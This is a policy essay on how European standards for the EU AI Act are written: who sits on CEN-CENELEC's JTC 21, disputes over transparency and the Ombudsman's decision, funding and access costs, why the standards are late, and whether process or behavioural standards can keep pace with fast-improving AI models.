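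Staying until a standard is finished matters as much as joining early, because the wording can still change. Suppose a consumer group persuades a committee in spring that companies "shall test" hiring software on older applicants, but the money for its only expert runs out by autumn. Someone could then propose replacing "shall test", which is a requirement, with "should consider testing", which is only a recommendation, and there may be nobody left in the meeting to object.

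Having more participants also helps, because a chair looks for consensus and a view that comes from many countries looks like consensus. A company with branches in several countries can join the national body in each. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". ECIPE (2023), a Brussels think tank, warned that giving national bodies more responsibility would turn one European discussion into 30 national ones, which multinationals could follow but small companies couldn't.

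Most of this evidence comes from interviews, many of them with critics. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, partly agreed with the critics. He said large corporations typically have more resources than nonprofits, and that many participants prefer standards about best practice to enforceable requirements. Comparing successive drafts with attendance lists would be a stronger test, but outsiders can't see the lists.

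### What one expert costs

Published figures allow only a rough estimate of what an employer spends to take part. If an expert costs €120,000 a year in salary and overheads and spends one day a week on a committee, the time costs €24,000 a year. Travel to two full meetings a year at €1,500 each brings the total to €27,000, excluding any membership fee for the national body. If the standard takes 40 months, as ISO/IEC 42001 did, the employer spends €90,000. The salary and travel costs are assumptions, and a specialist in testing advanced models could easily cost twice as much.

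The EU programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 experts, an average of about €7,800 each. At €27,000 a year for one expert's committee work, that covers about three and a half months. A large company could easily afford €108,000 a year to keep four experts on a committee, whereas a charity with a budget of €500,000 would spend 5% of it on one.

Companies sometimes host meetings too, though this is minor compared with four years of salaries. In February 2024, JTC 21 held a full meeting at Microsoft's office in Dublin. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) explains that the national body organising a meeting chooses the venue, and that a university hosted the next one, in Bath.

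### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory searched online, especially on LinkedIn, for people who said they took part in JTC 21, the committee writing standards for the AI Act. It found 143 and sorted them by employer.

| Group | People | Share of those found |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
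| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group concluded that business dominates the committee, because corporations and consultancies together made up 55% of its members. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, which usually sent one person each. Some multinationals sent several; Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee.

The search missed many members. The Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200 in January 2025, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, puts it at over 300. If there were 200 members, the true share of corporations and consultancies could be from 39% to 68%, depending on who was missed. The search may also overcount consultants, who have a commercial reason to advertise their membership.

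The European Commission has given two different accounts of whether most participants come from industry. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this natural for such technical work. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It based this on a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. The results are on the standards bodies' internal platform, and the Commission did not give a response rate in its reply.

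Uneven response rates could explain much of the difference. Suppose a committee has 300 members, 180 of whom work for industry. If a third of the industry members and 60% of the others fill in a questionnaire about diversity, 60 replies come from industry and 72 from elsewhere. Industry would then have 60% of the seats but only 45% of the replies.

How consultants are classified could matter just as much. Corporate Europe Observatory counts them with business because their clients may be companies, but a self-employed consultant might honestly tick "independent". If all 24 consultants in its count did so, consultants, academics and civil society would together make up 60 people, or 42%. The total would pass half if only 12 of the 29 "others" were officials or independents, so either claim could be based on the same 143 people.

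Industry is probably the largest group, and civil society on its own is a small minority. It is uncertain whether business holds more than half the seats. The committee could settle this by recording each expert's employer and, for consultants, who pays for them to take part. The High-Level Forum on European Standardisation (2024), which advises the Commission, has recommended that national bodies check the make-up of their committees every year and approach any missing groups.

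The number of seats a group holds is also a poor measure of how much of the work it does. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) has led the inclusiveness group since it began in 2023. The environmental coalition ECOS mostly just follows the work. The Commission is right that a committee without industry would lack expertise, since companies know how their systems are built and will have to apply the standards.

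### What the committee keeps private

Members of JTC 21 can see its minutes, drafts and membership list, but the public can't. CEN and CENELEC's rules say that working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work. Their code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. This rule applies only to the use of information from outside the official minutes, and participants can consent to disclosure.

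Even the committee's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. When Corporate Europe Observatory requested the experts' affiliations in 2025, the Commission, which was overseeing the committee, replied that it held no documents containing them.

Some privacy is justified, since an engineer may admit that a test doesn't work on her company's product only if nobody will quote her by name. But publishing a list of participants' employers would not reveal who said what. CEN and CENELEC publish more about AI than about most subjects, including a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, but the public enquiry comes after the committee has made most of its choices.

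Corporate Europe Observatory wants the standards committee to have rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which publish their membership and restrict conflicts of interest. The Commission objects that experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict, and that requiring this of the committee would exclude every company that sells AI. That is a good argument against copying all the rules but not against disclosure, since the committee could publish conflicts of interest without banning the people who have them.

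### The two judgments and the Ombudsman's decision

The campaign group's legal case rests on the Court of Justice's two rulings on harmonised standards. In *James Elliott Construction*, the Court treated the standards as part of EU law and held that the Commission must subject their development to "detailed monitoring". The second case, *Public.Resource.Org*, began when the Commission refused two nonprofits' request for copies of harmonised standards. A 2021 ruling upheld the refusal, but the Court of Justice overturned that ruling in March 2024, finding an "overriding public interest" in disclosure (Euronews, 2024).

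Corporate Europe Observatory argues that if these standards are law, and the Commission has a central role in producing them, the process must be as open as other lawmaking. By this reasoning, the public should be able to see the minutes, the experts' affiliations and the consultants' clients.

In the last, disputed step, the Commission extends its argument that drafts are not yet law to minutes and experts' contributions. It says it must withhold these documents if disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires their release. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took a more cautious view of the case law. In her letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she points out that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

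The commercial argument is reasonable for a nearly finished draft, which some readers might use instead of buying the standard, but it hardly applies to a list of names. The Commission's reasoning also implies that it should now release EN 18286, the quality management standard, to anyone who asks, because that text has had legal effect since its citation in October 2026.

Anjinho had opened her inquiry in September 2025. In her opening letter, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the Commission's denial of responsibility for the process was hard to reconcile with recent case law. The Commission then acknowledged that it had several "key responsibilities".

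The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of their work was meaningful. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means available to it to make their procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, she announced the outcome as a request for more transparency, with which the Commission doesn't have to comply.

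The current standardisation request already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small companies and civil society take part. It expires in February 2027, and the Commission could make a public list of participants' affiliations a condition of the next one. CEN and CENELEC could refuse the whole of the new request, but they would then give up the chance to write standards with legal effect.

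### Public money for taking part

The EU pays four organisations to represent interests that might otherwise be missing from standards work. The Commission's average yearly grants are €1.37 million to ANEC for consumers, €833,000 to ECOS for the environment, €366,000 to ETUC for workers and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. The total is about €4.2 million, of which 39% goes to Small Business Standards.

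These sums cover standards for every industry, so the share for AI must be much smaller. ETUC's grant would pay for about 13 experts at €27,000 each if the unions spent all of it on committees, but the grants also support policy work and keeping members informed. In a 2025 evaluation, the Commission found that EU money mostly offsets the four organisations' costs, so the grants roughly match the work they do now, though they might do more with more money. The organisations still struggle with the length of the process, the way standards bodies run themselves and a shortage of people who understand standards.

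Commission funding could make the four reluctant to criticise it, though ANEC at least has been outspoken. In *For a Standardisation Governance Act*, ANEC and another consumer organisation, BEUC, call for more funding and stronger rights for civil society, and want the EU to stop using standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. Galvagna (2023) gives a reason for such a limit in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute: standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret those rights.

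More funding for participation would help with expertise but do much less for legitimacy, because even a well-funded consumer expert has no vote on the finished text. A sensible division of work would have legislators decide how large a difference in shortlisting rates between men and women is acceptable, and the committee decide how to measure it. In the AI Act, legislators left much of the question of what is acceptable open, so committees are answering it by default.

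In December 2026, Small Business Standards and two other business groups also asked for stronger representation of small companies in the EU's planned reform, in their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026).

### Bringing in safety researchers

Safety researchers have two possible sources of EU support, neither specifically for AI safety. StandICT.eu funds individual experts who need help, and the Commission has offered grants for recruiting outside experts from universities, civil society and small companies. Universities tend to reward published papers more than work on standards, so a young researcher who spends a day a week on a committee may damage her career.

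Research funders could fix part of this by letting grantees include the cost of committee work in their grants and by counting a committee contribution as a research output, as they would a paper. A year of committee work at €27,000, or about £23,000, equals roughly 5% of the average Alignment Project grant.

Many researchers would be more useful working on a standard for a few weeks than for four years. A statistician, for example, could draft the clause on how many failure-free runs a developer needs before it can claim a given failure rate. At the salary assumed above, ten days of her time would cost about €5,500, which a small grant would cover. Someone would still have to defend the clause at later meetings, but the consumer and union representatives who already attend could do that.

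### Paying to read a standard

Standards bodies sell most of their documents and use the income to fund their work. CEN and CENELEC say that, in principle, people may copy and distribute a standard only under their sales policy, subject to the 2024 judgment. If anyone could read every cited standard for free, these bodies would probably lose some sales.

Standards bodies that made their documents free could replace the lost sales income by raising membership fees, but this would make it harder for charities and small firms to join and influence the standards. Charging for the documents, however, puts a burden on the public. At €150 each, ten standards would cost €1,500. A bank would barely notice that, but a rejected job applicant might have to pay it to find out whether a hiring tool met the rules.

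The judgment only partly helps that applicant. She can use it to request a cited standard from the Commission, but she must know the standard exists and wait for a reply. The judgment also doesn't cover international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 that have no legal effect under the Act, even though many companies advertise certificates based on them.

The fairest solution is for the EU to publish cited standards free of charge and compensate the standards bodies for lost sales. Taxpayers already fund part of the drafting, and courts and authorities will rely on the standards. The Commission has said only that it would have to assess how greater disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. Publishing their income from harmonised standards would show how much compensation they need.

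## Whether standards bodies can keep pace with AI systems

Committees with more safety researchers and more open records would probably write better standards, but might not write them faster. A European standard that supports a law takes about six years on average, from the Commission's work on the request to the standard's citation in the Official Journal. The Commission wants to cut this to four years, according to EUbusiness's *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). AI developers often replace their best models within months.

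### Two speeds

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. If that rate held, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year.

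| Period | What it means for standards | Growth in time horizon at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | – | About 10-fold |
| 3 years | ISO and IEC's limit for reaching the final vote | About 1,000-fold |
| 4 years | The Commission's target for a European standard | About 10,000-fold |
| 6 years | The present European average | About a million-fold |

The table compares scales and is not a forecast. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. Ten thousand times that is about 135 years of one person's working time, and nobody knows whether the trend could continue anywhere near that far.

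Long extrapolations also magnify small errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But changing a 3.6-month doubling time by up to 10% in either direction would put the time horizon's growth over four years anywhere from about 4,500-fold to 29,000-fold.

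More seriously, the trend may not apply outside METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's actual horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. Four months is a short period, but if Naam is right, the figures in the table are far too high for ordinary work. Standards bodies would still have a problem, because a horizon that doubled only once a year would grow 16-fold in four years.

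AI is also improving less evenly than a single curve suggests. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is a problem for standards committees because AI can help engineers build systems faster but can't yet do much of the work of deciding how to test them.

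As AI systems improve, some standards become outdated faster than others. After a tenfold increase in ability, a rule about keeping logs may need no change, while a set of test questions may become useless.

### How the AI Act's standards fell behind

The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it and said that month that the standards would be ready in 2026, as Kroet reported in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*. A Commission spokesman replied that companies could comply without standards, which are not mandatory, and that the Commission might offer temporary guidance.

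In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request and extended the deadline to August 2025. The standards bodies had already said the work would take until 2026, and they missed the new deadline too.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. They also allowed the committee to skip the formal vote on a standard if the public enquiry went well.

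By then it was clear that companies would have little time to apply the standards before the law took effect. On 29 May 2026, partly because the standards were missing, the European Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It moved the duties for high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies learned of the final decision only about nine weeks before the first of these duties would have applied. The 16-month delay for the listed uses gives companies more time to prepare, but it also postpones the Act's protection for people who apply for jobs or loans.

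The Commission cited the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The others were still under development, so most will probably miss the fourth-quarter 2026 target as well.

The first standard took 41 months from the original request, which is faster than the average of 4.4 years. The full process averages 6.1 years, but about 1.7 of those pass before the Commission adopts its request. If the remaining AI standards took 4.4 years from May 2023, the Commission would cite them around October 2027. Companies would then have about two months to apply them before the December deadline, and legislators would face pressure to postpone the law again.

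### Why the standards are late

Part of the delay has little to do with AI. CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* breaks down the time taken to produce standards that support EU laws. In 2024 the Commission took an average of 1.7 years to prepare and adopt a request. Drafting took 3.1 years for a text written in Europe and 4.4 years for one based on an international standard. Submission and citation took another 1.2 years. On these figures, a standard based on an international text takes about 7.3 years, close to the eight-year average that politicians had quoted before the paper was written.

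The two bodies blame much of the drafting time on the Commission's checks. European standards without a legal role take only about 2.6 years to draft if Europeans write them, and 2.7 if they come from ISO or IEC. The checks would therefore add about six months to a European text and 21 months to an international one. The standards bodies have an interest in this explanation, and standards that support safety laws may also take longer because they cover harder subjects. But the checks have become more important since the Court of Justice ruled that these standards are part of EU law. In *European product act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Ashton (2026) writes that the Court's judgments have made the delays worse.

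The AI request was also unusually broad, covering ten subjects and products as different as exam software and medical devices. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes JTC 21 as the largest and most inclusive committee anyone in the standards community has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries. Smith chairs the AIQI Consortium, which works on AI quality. A large committee has more knowledge to draw on, but its chair has to satisfy more people before declaring consensus.

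Legislators kept changing the law while the committee was working. For example, the Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, but the final Act, published in July 2024, did. The Commission then took another 11 months to update its request. This probably delayed the committee by less than 11 months, because its members could read the final Act themselves, but they still had to guess which of its changes the new request would reflect.

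Smith also points out that the Commission asked for standards on subjects where no state of the art exists. The committee therefore had to write down accepted methods for testing whether human oversight works, for example, when the field had none. It could write something vague, which the Commission's officials would reject, or invent a method and persuade hundreds of experts to agree to it.

The order in which the standards are being finished suggests that prior experience with a subject matters a lot. The same committee is writing all of them, in response to the same request and under the same consensus rules. The quality management standard was finished first, and companies already had decades of experience in that area with ISO 9001. The standards on accuracy, bias and robustness are taking longer. But the logging standard is also unfinished, even though engineers have kept software logs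 for decades, so a shortage of drafters probably matters too. Smith lists the limited resources of standards bodies among the causes of delay.

Delays in other industries suggest that new technology is not the only reason standards take so long. The revision of a European cement standard has taken more than a decade, though cement changes much more slowly than AI.

### Small drafting groups and skipped votes

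The October 2025 package speeds up the stages that the standards bodies control. Eight people can settle a paragraph's wording in an afternoon, while a working group might need several meetings. Skipping the formal vote also removes the round of revision that normally comes before it.

Skipping the formal vote would save a limited amount of time. The quality management standard took about eight months from the start of its public enquiry to the end of its formal vote. Without the vote, it could have been ready some weeks or months sooner, but its citation would still have taken another three months.

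The measures were controversial inside the committee, where Smith reports heated debates among experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. Smith sees these as a real conflict between meeting the deadline and reaching broad consensus on sound texts. The objecting experts have a strong point about who does the drafting. The boards wanted the small group to consist of people who were already active, often those whose employers can afford it. The working groups receive each draft only "for information and final comments", after the main choices have been made. A consumer representative who has spent three years in a working group could find that somebody else had rewritten her section.

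CEN and CENELEC reply that they consulted organisations representing consumers, workers and small companies, and that anyone can still comment during the public enquiry. But if the enquiry is positive and the committee skips the vote, it will deal with those comments only in the next version of the standard. Suppose a commenter shows that a clause on bias would let a company test for discrimination by sex and by age but never by both together. The committee could normally correct the clause before the vote, but under the package the faulty clause could gain legal effect and protect companies until the committee finished a revision.

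A better compromise would keep the small drafting group and let the committee skip the vote only if nobody reports a serious fault during the enquiry. Small groups are good at writing clear text, and the risk comes mainly from treating comments as optional.

### Common specifications and codes

The Commission can bypass the committee by writing a common specification, which avoids the need for consensus among hundreds of experts and the wait for a separate citation. Threatening to write one may also encourage a slow committee to finish.

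Industry groups dislike common specifications, partly because they want to keep an industry-led system and partly because they find the Commission's procedure for writing them unclear. In June 2026, the Parliament and the Council reached a deal on common specifications for various other product laws. Ashton explains that the deal lets the Commission write one without first asking the standards bodies only as a last resort. The Commission must report which other measures failed, and its power to write one this way expires after 48 months. The deal also encourages the Commission to publish the names of any outsiders who help draft them.

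Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, identifies two other problems. Nobody has settled the copyright question, which affects whether common specifications can be both freely accessible and compatible with international standards. Adopting them before the wider reform of the standards system could also leave companies with conflicting rules. The second concern was justified, because the procedure in the Commission's October 2026 reform proposal differs from the one in the package behind the June deal, according to ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis published by a Greek organisation for open technologies.

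A more basic limit for AI is that officials know no more than the committee about how to test for a problem researchers still don't understand, and they would have to consult many of the same experts. A common specification therefore makes sense when a committee is deadlocked over a sound method, but it would do little where no such method exists.

Codes of practice are quicker to produce than standards. The EU's code for general-purpose models came out in July 2025, only a year after the Act. That speed justifies the code's weaker legal force, as long as the Commission revises the code when better tests appear. If it stayed the same for five years, it would have the same weaknesses as a standard and less legal force.

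### Interim and outside specifications

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation to replace the one from 2012. The proposal would let companies use interim documents as evidence of compliance while a committee finishes the full standard. These documents could include technical specifications, which usually appear sooner than full standards.

Small companies could benefit most from interim specifications, because they can rarely afford to develop their own methods while they wait for a final standard. Davide Galli, the president of the small-business association SMEunited, expects that citing technical specifications would give such companies legal certainty sooner, according to EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). However, fewer people will have examined an interim text. It can also become permanent by accident, since companies that have built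 their procedures around it will resist a stricter final version. It would help if each specification lapsed after two years unless the committee renewed it, because the committee would then have to check regularly whether it still worked.

The proposal would also let the Commission use technical specifications from outside the official European system and ask other standards developers to do urgent or highly specialised work. Adach (2026) lists poor adaptation to fast-moving technologies, particularly software, among the 2012 law's problems in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. Adach's organisation, OpenForum Europe, promotes open-source software and wants its members to have a larger role. But the argument has merit, because engineers already develop many of the most important software standards outside CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.

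A European committee that started work today on a protocol for connecting AI agents, for example, would finish years after MCP and A2A had become established. It could more usefully check those protocols and say which parts satisfy the law. The check would need to be thorough because early versions of MCP had no rules on access. Outside bodies may also give companies more control than a national standards body would, and several small-business groups fear that relying on outside bodies too readily would fragment the standards system.

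CEN and CENELEC have offered to bring outside specifications into the European system through their own "Standardization Hub". This would reduce the risk of conflicting standards. The two bodies would also remain in charge of a process meant to reduce their own delays, so its success would depend on whether they could approve a good text within months.

### What the proposed regulation could change

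The Commission estimates that the measures in its proposal would reduce the average time from six years to four. Its own procedures are a good place to start, because preparing a request and then submitting and citing the standard take 2.9 years on average. If the Commission and the standards bodies completed these steps in one year, the total would fall to about 4.2 years without any change to the drafting.

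The Commission's average citation time fell from 0.9 years in 2024 to 0.7 in 2026. CEN and CENELEC now offer standards for citation as soon as they publish them. They used to do so in quarterly batches, which added about 0.3 years. Orgalim, an association of European technology companies, wants a binding limit of nine to 12 months for requests, which would cut eight to 11 months from the present 1.7 years. It also suggests shortening votes and dropping the periods set aside for translation. Shorter votes would save less time and would be hardest on small organisations, which have few people to read a long draft.

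The proposal includes clearer deadlines for requested standards, which would help only if the people writing the standards could realistically meet them. The AI Act's two deadlines were clear, and the standards bodies missed both. A deadline could even make a standard worse if the committee met it by leaving out the difficult requirements.

Parts of the proposal aim at fairness as well as speed. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ reports that standards bodies would have to publish a list of the interested parties that took part in developing each standard. For AI standards, this could settle the argument over how many participants work for industry, if the lists included their employers. The proposal would also create public repositories of standards that are free to read.

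Providing free access to standards costs money, which could slow the writing of new ones. BusinessEurope, which represents large companies, wants the law to guarantee compensation for standards bodies. The small-business groups fear that free access will use up funds that now help their experts attend committees. If that happened, fewer independent experts would help write the standards, even though the public could read them more easily. The EU should therefore fund both free access and the experts' participation.

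ANEC, the consumer organisation, would go further and replace the present system with a permanent, independent mechanism inside the Commission, where legal and technical experts could assess standards against fundamental rights. For AI, salaried experts would have a clear advantage over volunteers who attend one day a week, because they could maintain a standard continuously. But the mechanism would lose some of the practical knowledge that companies bring, and the Commission would have to pay enough to attract people who can test advanced models, which UK AISI and US CAISI already struggle to do.

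The Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, so it will probably come too late for the first set of AI standards. Even if it succeeded completely, standards would still take four years to develop, while AI systems change several times a year. The more important question is therefore what to include in a standard, knowing that it will be several years old when people use it.

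### Whether to standardise processes or behaviour

Many standards experts argue that a standard should describe how an organisation works, because good processes outlast any particular model. A rule that a named person must review the test results and approve each release would have suited a simple hiring tool in 2020 and suits an AI agent today. The company can adopt a better test as soon as researchers publish one, without waiting for a committee to revise the standard. The same standard can also serve a hospital and a bank, which need very different tests. The success of ISO 9001, which companies have used for decades in industries that have changed greatly, supports this view.

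Critics reply that such standards last because they don't settle how much risk is acceptable. Under ISO/IEC 42001, for example, a company sets its own limits on risk. The danger comes from what a model does, and a well-run company can still release a model that helps people break into networks.

A developer's procedure might require it to test every new model on hacking tasks that would take a skilled person up to four hours. A model with a time horizon of one hour, which was about the best available in March 2025, would probably fail most of the longest tasks. A model with a horizon of 27 hours would pass nearly all of them. The test would not show how capable the second model was, but the developer could truthfully tell an auditor that it had followed the same procedure both times.

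Supporters of process standards have a good answer to part of this problem. A standard could require developers to replace a test once a model passes, say, 90% of it. That rule would stay useful however capable models became. The standard could also require developers to have outsiders check the new test, since METR's researchers warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Process standards cannot establish what result should stop a release. If the developer sets that limit, it can raise it when a promising model exceeds it. Someone outside the company has to set the limit, and for the worst dangers that should be a legislature or regulator rather than a standards committee. Critics of process standards are therefore right that they are too weak on their own for advanced models, though supporters are right that a standard full of specific questions would soon be useless.

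The best design would put only the lasting duties in a formal standard, such as when to test, what evidence to keep and when to replace a test. A public body with its own technical staff would maintain a separate list of current tests and revise it every few months. UK AISI and US CAISI already update their own tests this way, and the EU's AI Office could do the same.

EU law makes this arrangement awkward, because the presumption of conformity covers only text that the Commission has cited. If every update to the list of tests had to be cited, each would take about eight months longer, at the current average. METR's time horizon would grow about fivefold in that time at its present rate. Leaving the list outside the presumption would be simpler. A company that followed the standard would then have legal protection for its procedures but would still have to defend its choice of tests and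 their results.

### The harm of standardising too early

A bad standard can be worse than none. If the Commission cites a standard with a weak test, the presumption of conformity protects every company that passes the test. Developers may also train their models to do well on it without making them safer. And once hundreds of companies have bought software and hired staff to run the test, they will resist a better one because it would cost them more.

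SWE-bench Verified, for example, stayed useful as a programming test for only about 18 months. If the Commission had requested a standard based on it when it was released in August 2024, the standard would have gained legal effect around January 2029 at the average speed. That is nearly three years after OpenAI gave up on the test, so auditors would have been checking scores that the field no longer trusted.

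Delaying standards causes problems too. Without an agreed method, each developer can choose the scorer that makes its model look safest, and outsiders can't compare the results. Delay can also be expensive for manufacturers. Smith explains that before the EU had harmonised standards for the cybersecurity of radio equipment, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for costly assessments by notified bodies. This gave them a strong reason to want the standards finished.

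Most companies that sell high-risk AI do not have that reason, because the Act lets them assess their own products whether or not a standard exists. The late standards also delayed the law, so a company that dislikes the law could now see an advantage in slowing the committee down, though there is no evidence that any company has deliberately done so. Legislators could remove this advantage by keeping the next deadline and requiring an outside assessment wherever a standard is still missing, as the Act already does for biometric systems. There may be too few qualified assessors to cover every product at once, so legislators could begin with the uses that affect the most people.

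The right time to standardise also differs by subject. Committees can safely write rules now for keeping logs, recording a model's version and reporting how many tests it failed, because engineers understand these tasks and a poor rule would be easy to correct. A method for detecting deception should first pass a trial in which several independent laboratories apply it to the same models. If they reach nearly the same results, a committee could publish it as a technical specification with an expiry date. If they don't, public money would be better spent on further research than on paying experts to negotiate the wording of a test that doesn't work.
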